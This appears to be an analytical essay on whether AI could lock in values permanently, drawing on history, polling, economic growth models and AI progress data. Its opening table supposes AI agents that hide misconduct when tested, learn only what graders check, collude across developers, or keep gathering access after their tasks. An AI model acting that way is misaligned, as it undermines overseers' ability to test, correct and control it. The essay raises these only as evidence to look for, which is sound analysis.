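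Future results could move a fair-minded person in either direction.

| Sense of "alien" | Evidence that would support Hanson | Evidence that would support Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the world | Newer models and people group things alike, even in unusual moral cases | More capable models rely on concepts that people cannot follow |
| Holding values | Models behave just as well when they don't recognise a test | Newer models hide more misconduct, or pursue goals that people can't put into words |
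| Generalising | Models that learn mostly by reinforcement still apply ethical lessons broadly | Such models learn what graders check and ignore the lesson elsewhere |
| Behaving with power | Agents with real access refuse to join a plot and report it to people | Agents from rival developers unite, or keep gathering access after finishing their tasks |

The evidence about power would matter most, since even an AI system with strange concepts could live peacefully with people if it reliably gave up control when asked. Good behaviour by one group of agents would not settle the question, because they might have recognised the test. It would be more persuasive if agents from several developers reported one another's misconduct when they had something to gain by keeping quiet, and if they still did so after researchers removed any sign of test recognition from their internal activity.

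## Whether values stay fixed or drift over long periods

Value lock-in has to last for millions of years, and no experiment can run that long. Tests of present AI systems cover days or months. The evidence comes instead from what caused rulers, states and moral opinions to change in the past, and from early signs of how AI affects what people believe.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes conquest by an immortal power from competition that selects the fittest values. Most of his objections and most of the historical evidence concern the immortal power.

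### Immortality without stability

Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to win control or to keep values steady. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change greatly, as do individual people's values during their lives. Software can also last forever, yet programmers keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots". A commenter on the review adds that firms decay as their founders leave and the knowledge that made them successful is lost or diluted. Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning cannot change, as some people expect.

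His examples show that living forever doesn't by itself preserve values. They do less to weaken Finnveden and colleagues' argument, which relies on repeated technical checks as well as immortality. Firms and nations are also not immortal in the way a stored mind would be, because their members come and go. Software rots largely because the machines and programs around it change, and an untouched copy on an untouched machine would keep doing the same thing. Rot is therefore a serious problem for an institution that has to adapt, but less so for one willing to keep its surroundings unchanged.

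Hanson also points out that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its unchallenged control would not last forever. This is a fair correction to anyone who uses "forever" literally, but values that lasted until then would still count as locked in.

### Why past regimes fell

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that past instability is weak evidence about the future, because AGI could remove its main causes: foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt.

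Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without fighting it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no outside threats, though whether any power could establish one is a separate question.

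Even a state without rivals might not last. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of farming societies in which 30 per cent of states collapsed from internal crises and their neighbours annexed the rest. Very large states had few rivals able to invade them, yet all the largest empires collapsed from within. In the model, a growing population eventually uses up the opportunities open to its elite. An institution staffed by AI might have no ambitious elite that needs such opportunities, so the simulation is a poor guide to how long such an institution would last. It does show that a state safe from invasion can still collapse for other reasons.

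The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that how long a totalitarian state survives depends mainly on succession. In an extract from his work on Econlib (2005), he observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. He argues that a totalitarian state needs successors who believe in it. But as long as it has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their belief in the system. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and any political movement towards world government.

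In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) agrees that the successions after Stalin and Mao brought more reform-minded leaders to power. But these are only two cases, and North Korea has twice passed power from father to son without abandoning its system.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, fitted a survival model to databases of political leaders to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report an average of four extra years, on top of about 12. A dictator's risk of losing power starts high, falls as he gets rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and most lose power to the people around them.

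Caplan, by contrast, said in a 2018 interview that an ageless Stalin would have an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia. That implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34 per cent a year since 1953, when Stalin died. A dictator with an expected rule of 16 years would face a risk of about 6 per cent a year and have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting those 65 years. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Stalin had already killed most of his rivals and was far more secure than the average dictator. Yet even at Caplan's rate, he would have ruled for about another 290 years on average.

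Sandberg's average could also miss a rare exception. Records of ordinary dictators would not show whether one ageless dictator in a hundred could find a way to rule for 10,000 years. Rulers may already be getting better at avoiding removal. Nyrup, a researcher at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, though longer lives might also explain the rise.

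Ending ageing would therefore remove only a modest part of the danger to most dictators. They would gain more if loyal AI replaced the colleagues who might overthrow them. Of the four causes, AGI would most clearly remove revolt, provided the AI stayed loyal.

New technology has changed values by favouring some groups over others. For example, farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality. Technology has also helped particular ideas to spread, as printing helped Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues reply that these upheavals would end once people had invented every major technology, and that a dominant power with loyal AI would be too strong to overtake even before then. This answers the worry about rivals well, but it is less convincing about ideas, since Protestantism won over princes as well as their subjects. Rulers who keep reading and arguing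 could change their minds without losing power.

### Whether large institutions decay

Hanson's idea of rot suggests another cause of collapse, which could operate even without enemies. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a mathematical version, in which the burden of administering an empire grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion. If x is an empire's territory as a share of its peak, and t is the number of years since the peak, their equation is

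dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt)).

Here r is the basic rate of expansion and α is the rate at which the burden grows. Before the peak, t is negative, so the expression in brackets is positive and the empire expands. After the peak, the expression is negative and the empire shrinks.

The curve closely fits the territory of 14 empires, from the Mongol to the British. For Britain, α is about 7 per cent a year. As a check, Roman and colleagues compare this with the growth in the number of British colonial officers overseas, from roughly 1,000 in about 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7 per cent a year.

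The equation's close fit doesn't show why the empires declined. The equation makes every empire shrink eventually, and all 14 had already shrunk when the researchers chose them. The researchers also smoothed the records and removed some abrupt losses of territory. Nazi Germany fits the curve too, although foreign armies destroyed it. If the burden of administration doubled every ten years whatever rulers did, nothing could last a million years, but a few centuries of data about human officials can't support such a general law. The study makes Hanson's suspicion of large organisations more plausible, but it doesn't show that AI would share their weakness.

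### How low the yearly risk must be

An institution with a constant yearly risk of collapse h has an even chance of lasting a million years if

(1 − h)^1,000,000 = ½.

The solution is just under 7 in 10 million. Human institutions have never come close to this.

Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires fitted a constant risk of collapse, with an average lifetime of about 220 years. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about alien civilisations, finds the same pattern among past human civilisations, with an average of 336 years, but cautions that the sample is unrepresentative and biased. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, covers the reigns of Chinese emperors over more than two thousand years. It likewise finds that the risk of a reign ending did not depend on how long the emperor had ruled, and that half of reigns ended within ten years.

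| Record | Yearly risk | How many times too high for an even chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient empires (Arbesman) | 0.45% | About 6,600 |
| Past civilisations (*Contact Inequality*) | 0.30% | About 4,300 |
| Reigns of Chinese emperors (Haywood and colleagues) | About 7% | About 100,000 |

A larger analysis of states, described by the website Resilience, found a different pattern, in which the risk of collapse rises for the first two centuries and then stays high. Neither pattern shows states becoming safer with age, as a permanent state would have to.

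If foreign intervention, succession, technology and revolt contributed equally to the risk of collapse Arbesman found, and AGI completely removed three of them, the average empire would last 880 years instead of 220. To give an empire an even chance of lasting a million years, AGI would have to cut the total risk by about 99.985 per cent.

The historical record therefore strongly supports Hanson if AI-run institutions would be much like human ones, but it can't show whether they would be. Arbesman's empires lasted about 9,000 years in total. Historians would need to observe more than four million years without a collapse to be 95 per cent confident that a type of institution had an annual risk of collapse below 7 in 10 million.

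A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk also shouldn't rely on an average. If an AI-run institution has a 90 per cent chance of facing a yearly risk of ending of 1 in 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of facing one of only 1 in 10 million, it has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the yearly risk is the lower one. Using the average yearly risk, about 1 in 1,100, would wrongly put the chance near zero. The forecast depends most on the probability that AGI would make an institution fundamentally different from any before it, and past empires provide no figure for that.

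### Old institutions and present attitudes

Records of empires are also an imperfect guide to values, because values can change under a surviving government or outlast one that falls. The Roman Empire adopted Christianity without collapsing, and Islam outlived the early caliphates.

Some economists have found traces of old events in present attitudes. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that people in Africa whose ethnic groups lost more members to the slave trades are less trusting today. The economist Morgan Kelly objected that many such studies overstate how certain their results are, because neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons. When he replaced the historical causes with random geographical patterns, the patterns often predicted modern differences just as well.

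If a study covers 400 districts in 25 regions, and the districts within each region are nearly identical, it has closer to 25 independent observations than 400. Its margin of error should be about four times as wide as a simple calculation suggests. Even the findings that survive this criticism usually concern one attitude over a few centuries. They show that the past can have lasting effects, which is a far weaker form of persistence than one set of values governing a civilisation.

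### Values that win by competition

Hanson's other process is competition, which requires no ruler. If people with a particular value start as 1 per cent of the population and their numbers grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they will make up more than 99 per cent after a thousand years. But if a new technology then reverses their advantage, they will lose ground at the same rate. Competition therefore produces fixed values only once the conditions that favour them stop changing.

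For competition to change which values are common, values must also affect who succeeds. If AI systems could pursue power equally well whatever their final goals, as Finnveden and colleagues think possible, competition would no longer favour any of those goals. The variety of values might then last, even if each one's share stopped changing. Someone who fears uniformity should worry much less about that outcome than about conquest.

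### How moral opinions change

Hanson expects human values to change enormously even without AI, and doubts that careful reasoning will be the main cause. Opinion polls support the claim that moral views can change quickly. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. Support for legally recognising same-sex marriages rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022.

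Many Americans must have changed their minds about same-sex marriage, because generational replacement can't fully explain the rise in support. People who had reached adulthood since 1996 made up about 45 per cent of American adults in 2022. If all of them had supported same-sex marriage, and support among older people had stayed at 27 per cent, total support would have been only about 60 per cent, below the actual level.

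In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says moral progress may depend on new generations, much as the physicist Max Planck thought science advanced when older scientists died. Judging by the polls, large changes can also happen because living people change their minds, at least on some questions. Sandberg likewise calls the evidence for Planck's view mixed. An end to ageing might slow moral change, but there is little reason to think that change would stop.

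The polls can't show whether reasoning was responsible. People may have found an argument convincing, discovered that a friend was gay or followed everyone else. The abolition of slavery is just as hard to interpret. Campaigners in Britain spent decades making moral arguments, but slavery in the United States ended after a civil war, and enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolt. Hanson's doubts about reasoning are fair, though he doesn't measure how much it contributes.

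Both changes in the polls extended a familiar institution to people it had excluded. Hanson's comparison between AI systems and future humans requires that later generations might abandon the restraints that keep them from robbing or killing their elders, and the changes in the polls are much weaker evidence for that. Some human values may change within decades while others barely change.

### Whether reflection would bring values together

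With enough reflection, people and perhaps AI systems might come to agree on values instead of drifting endlessly. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that most humans might end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good. Institutions that began with very different values might also converge, for example if there were moral truths that any careful thinker could discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions could keep their original values. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would refuse.

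If values converged from nearly every starting point, early events would matter much less. A lock-in event would then remove little uncertainty, except about whether someone would interrupt the convergence.

Even a slight tendency to converge could matter over a million years. In a simple model, a society's values move one unit in a random direction each century. After 10,000 centuries, they would typically be about 100 units from where they began. If reflection also closed 1 per cent of the distance to some shared conclusion each century, they would typically be within about seven units of that conclusion.

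Nobody knows whether reflection tends to lead societies to the same values. Countries may come to hold similar moral views through reasoning, or because they trade, watch the same films and imitate successful neighbours. A clean test would need societies that reflected for centuries without any contact. MacAskill points out that if people can edit their own minds, their final values may depend on which changes they happen to make first. Convergence is a real possibility, but the present evidence is too weak to rely on it.

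### Signs that AI narrows opinion

AI might also slow moral change long before anyone could build a permanent institution. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. A chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them to people who regard it as an independent source. Hearing their own views repeated makes these people more confident, as if they had found new evidence. Developers then train the next version on these more confident opinions.

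In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each regularly receives fresh evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group becomes confident of a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled confidence is multiplied each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If it is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and fresh evidence leads everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, the recycled confidence grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 circuits while fresh evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors determine the result. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

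The result depends on people not realising that the AI is echoing them. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking, or AI that learns from sources other than people, could pull a group away from false beliefs, but they leave open how strongly.

They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on one of four contentious subjects, such as whether population decline would benefit young people. In each round, they consulted an apparent expert that was really summarising the group's own views. In all four cases, the agents' opinions converged at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation shows how opinion could narrow, but it doesn't show that human opinion does, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert and language models may be more suggestible than people.

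The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas usually were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). If every pair fell within the same hundredth of the tree, the score would be about 0.7.

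The main tests covered ideas related to morality, politics or religion. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among messages to GPT-4 | Diversity fell (p < 0.05) |
| Trend among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diversity rose (p < 0.05) |
| Change in trend when a new version arrived | Turned downwards in all three cases (p < 0.05) |
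| Heavy users compared with themselves, after new versions | Diversity fell (p = 0.07) |

The downward turns are the most interesting result because most other influences on users would change gradually, not on the day the website switched versions. When Qiu and colleagues used other measures and sets of messages to repeat the comparison of heavy users, all six results pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant.

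A new version could also change what people write for reasons unrelated to feedback. It might refuse more requests, for example, or write better code and so attract different questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell. Their measure also tracks the subjects people mention rather than what they believe, and two users who write only about abortion may disagree completely about it.

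Earlier experiments found that AI could reduce the diversity of people's opinions or strengthen their biases, though often in artificial laboratory tasks. Research on recommendation algorithms, the closest parallel, has produced conflicting findings about whether they trap people in echo chambers. AI may well be narrowing opinion in some settings, but the WildChat results are too mixed to show that this is happening across society, and they concern models from 2023 and early 2024.

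Qiu and colleagues call a belief locked in when it becomes dominant and persistent, a much lower standard than governing civilisation for millions of years. People can switch to a rival chatbot, developers can change how they train their models, and a new generation may tire of the old consensus. If a society had even a 1 per cent chance each year of escaping such a consensus, the chance of it lasting a thousand years would be less than 1 in 20,000. The consensus would be more dangerous if it prevailed just as people were setting up institutions that AI could make permanent. The founders might then preserve the opinions of a period when views were unusually narrow, believing that everyone had come to agree.

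## Whether one power could outgrow all its rivals

Finnveden and colleagues make the strongest argument for value lock-in, which assumes an institution that nobody can challenge. If nobody gets that far ahead, anyone who wants to lock in the future's values will still have rivals who want something else. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill's book offers only one scenario "remotely up to this task" of taking over the world. That scenario is foom, a sudden leap by one AI project, which Hanson considers very unlikely.

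But a power might also come to dominate gradually, by growing faster than its rivals for long enough.

### Sudden leaps and small steps

People who expect one power to pull ahead think a lead in AI tends to grow, because the developer with the best AI can use it to research and build even better AI while its rivals work with inferior tools. Others expect advances to spread too quickly for a lead to grow this way, because rivals copy one another's methods, trade, and specialise in what they do best, so each one's progress helps the rest.

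Hanson's case for the second view rests on how innovation has usually happened. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he asked how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. The best locomotives of each period since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. Large ideas also need many smaller ones to make them work. Hanson expects intelligence likewise to be a collection of many fairly specific tools, with no single secret that one team could find first. He said he might change his mind if shown one innovation that hugely improved a system's performance, or an important design difference between human brains and those of other primates.

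In the same interview, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, an estimate that now looks far too long. His claim about lumpiness has held up better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Smooth progress can still be fast, though. If AI could take thousands of small steps while its rivals took a hundred, it would end up far ahead without making a leap. Hanson's evidence counts against a single decisive discovery, but much less against a long run of ordinary discoveries made very quickly.

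### How a lead grows

Suppose two economies start out equal, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years. After ten years the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold, so the first is 32 times as large as the second and makes up 97 per cent of their combined size.

This assumes the difference in growth rates lasts, and that neither economy runs short of land, energy or anything else. If the slower economy learned the faster one's methods after five years and then kept pace, the leader's share would stop rising at about 85 per cent. Trade could narrow the gap sooner.

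Now suppose a rival copies everything the leader does, but always four months later. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable. In general, with a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, the gap is

2^(L/D).

A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in power. This calculation depends on the lag staying the same when progress speeds up. If AI also made copying faster and cut the lag to one month, the gap would return to a factor of two. A more capable system also may not bring proportionally more power. For example, North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack.

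### Davidson on outgrowing the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether one country could become dominant through economic growth. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

In recent history countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson argues that AGI could make growth speed up over time, because a country could spend its output on building more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If it did, and each country grew on its own, a larger economy would grow faster simply because it was larger. Davidson illustrates this with the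 equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, and k is 1/6,000.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes at the very end. In year 100 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow before then. How far ahead the leader gets depends on when that happens. Davidson thinks output might eventually double within weeks, which would be more than fast enough for the leader to outgrow its rivals.

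Davidson's first difficulty is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, everyone else could form a bloc with the other three-quarters and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the US could pass half by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70 per cent. A quarter share can't grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73 per cent. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

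No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced computer chips takes equipment and skills from many countries, and a leader that suddenly cut itself off would have to recreate them. Davidson answers that if ending trade temporarily cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

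He takes the spread of technology more seriously. China and Japan grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting foreign inventions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped others reproduce it just by showing how performance improved with more computing. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of any AI they can buy access to, and they can take apart any robot to learn how it works.

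AI companies would also have strong commercial reasons to help foreigners. Superintelligent American AI would still need factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the US. An American company might sell its AI's advice to German manufacturers, who would use it to build robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the gains.

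Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A free society might not make that effort, since it would mean excluding friendly democracies and accepting slower growth for a time, but a small group that had taken over the country in a coup might. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends the existing limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

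Members of such a bloc might worry that some of them would be abandoned next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can abandon the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later abandon the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could keep its own economy from splitting. A bloc united by ideology might still dominate the world without its members agreeing on much else.

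Space could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth alone, a leader would eventually run out of things to invent, and others would catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed the solar system's resources while it produced 90 per cent of the world's output might keep that share. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with only 60 per cent could claim nearly all of those resources. If it could, expanding into space would give it a dominance it didn't have on Earth.

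### A single company

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need to monopolise the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

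When he wrote the essay, Davidson expected capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years, during which it would have to keep its monopoly and persuade its government not to intervene. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if AI had already improved itself greatly through better software. He still considers the outcome unlikely, and the government's response seems the biggest obstacle.

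### How close the race is now

Leads in AI are currently short. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

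Those 17 changes were between models, and the new top model often came from the same developer as the old one. Going by the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the top model for most of the time from August 2025 to June 2026, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for about three weeks in November and December. OpenAI was usually only slightly ahead of several close rivals. In June 2026, its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points.

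The lags between countries and between types of model are longer. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The table applies the earlier formula to these lags. The doubling times are illustrations, since a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of power.

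| Lag | Months | Gap if capability doubles every four months | Gap if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, average | 4 | 2 times | 16 times |
| China behind the US, smallest | 4 | 2 times | 16 times |
| China behind the US, average | 7 | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| China behind the US, largest | 14 | 11 times | 16,384 times |

The lags are uncertain. Open models were also eight points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two measures can differ because the best score rises in steps.

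In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong sees little sign that the winner will take all. He reasons that if the top model's edge over the rest has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI models are becoming a commodity. His conclusion may be right, but the percentages are weak support for it. Like the Celsius scale, the ECI has no natural zero, so a different choice of zero would change the percentages.

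Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* takes the opposite view, that OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling away while Meta and xAI fall behind. But Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, was only about three points below the leader on Epoch AI's index, which is roughly three months of progress. The essay's argument about computer security is more persuasive. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, and planned to use it first to find flaws in critical systems. Some doubt that Mythos is that good. But if attackers have a powerful model, defenders need one at least as good, so even a small lead can be very valuable in computer security.

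Restricted access also makes public rankings a poorer guide to power, because they compare models that outsiders can test, while a developer or its chosen partners may already be using something better. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which AI spending for the median researcher jumped in late July. His best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A head start of a few weeks matters little at the present pace, but could matter a great deal if progress became much faster.

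### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead in AI will produce a larger lead only if better AI makes AI research much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about this account, reports that the company's Claude models write 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before it introduced its coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code. These are the company's figures about its own product, and more code does not mean equally more progress, since AI may write long programs that achieve little.

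Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the effect would have to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI alone keeps speeding up its own progress, even if developers add no more people or computing power. Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, exceed 1:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1;
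- how much research effort grows with each extra point on Epoch AI's index;
- how many points better algorithms add, which they put at about 6.5 each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold.

The second number must therefore be more than about 0.15, which means each point has to make research roughly 15 per cent more productive. If algorithms become three times as efficient, that adds about seven points. At 15 per cent a point, research becomes nearly three times as productive, which is about enough to produce the next tripling as quickly as the last. At 9 per cent a point, research becomes less than twice as productive, and progress slows unless people add something else.

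Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has risen by roughly 9 per cent for each point models have gained since coding agents appeared. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points over that period, which works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity.

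According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. But the average would not show a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

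In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 per cent figure is therefore modest evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself, and it gives little idea of how soon that might change.

Even a strong effect could run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The low-hanging apples may go quickly, leaving the hard ones for people. A METR experiment described by The Decoder fits this comparison. People had made 82 improvements that together made training a small language model 33 times faster, or about 4 per cent faster per improvement. Six AI models then tried to speed up the training further, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and made only small contributions. The 82 small improvements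 also look much like Hanson's locomotives.

Cunningham and colleagues describe other bottlenecks. AI might improve only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half the computing power and AI eliminates almost all the computing needed for one of them, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Developers may also lack the chips to test the ideas that AI produces. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where it can easily check the results, without becoming equally good at running factories or governments. A developer with such a narrow lead might get the best results on a software benchmark but be unable to outgrow any rival's economy.

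### What a close race can show

These figures support Hanson's view of the present. Several developers are close together, advances spread within months, and nobody has yet shown that AI can sustain its own acceleration. The figures are much weaker evidence about a period of far faster growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate. According to the paper, this would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, China's average lag of seven months would equal almost six years of progress at today's rate.

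The lag might not stay the same. People would still need time to negotiate licences, build factories and train staff, so those parts of copying might not speed up. The leader could also stop selling its best models and give most of its research to AI systems, leaving fewer employees for rivals to hire or bribe. On the other hand, a follower's own AI could reverse-engineer products quickly, and shortages of chips or electricity might hold the leader back while others caught up. We can't tell from today's race, because developers now mostly want customers and have little reason to hide everything they know.

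Counting companies can also overstate the number of rival powers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with each other, but all three are subject to the American government, which could restrict whom they sell to or order them to share their models. In a struggle with other countries, they may amount to a single power. That is partly why the largest risks in the 23 per cent estimate involve heads of government.

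Hanson therefore seems right that no one is currently pulling far ahead of everyone else in AI, but too quick to treat foom as the only route to dominance. A country or bloc could also become dominant in many small steps if it began with more than half of world output, grew extremely fast and kept its technology to itself. Each condition is hard to meet, and other countries might use force before the country or bloc had met all three. A large bloc is a more plausible candidate for dominance than a single company.

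### Signs of a lasting lead

The clearest warning that one power could outgrow all its rivals would be a developer or country whose lead grew over several generations of models. A long-held lead would mean less if the runner-up were always only slightly behind.

Anyone tracking the lag in months would also need to track the speed of progress. If the best score began to rise by 28 points a year and Chinese models remained seven months behind, the gap in scores would double from about eight points to 16.

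Evidence from inside the companies would come earlier. It would be worrying if one developer gained far more than 15 per cent in research productivity from each new point while its rivals gained much less, or if it relied on a private model far better than any it sold. Outsiders can see little of this now. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

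If a country were outgrowing all its rivals, the signs would be in the physical economy: a share of world output approaching half, a ban on selling advanced AI and robots abroad, and factories that could build enough new factories to double their number in months. If German firms were instead building the latest robots with American AI, and other countries were reproducing each advance within weeks, several powers might remain even if growth were very rapid.

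## Whether the remedies would themselves centralise control

If several powers are still competing when AI makes permanent institutions possible, keeping the future open requires stopping all of them from locking in their values. That takes power, and whoever holds it might use it to lock in their own values.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. West Germany's 1949 constitution is a modest example. Its drafters had seen the Nazis dismantle a democracy partly by legal means, so they barred later parliaments from ever amending away human dignity or democratic government. These few permanent limits were meant to stop any later government from taking total control.

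In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson quotes MacAskill as favouring protection for free speech, more political experiments, and international norms or laws that keep any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law keeps one company from dominating a market. MacAskill doesn't think people can just leave cultures to compete, because the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others.

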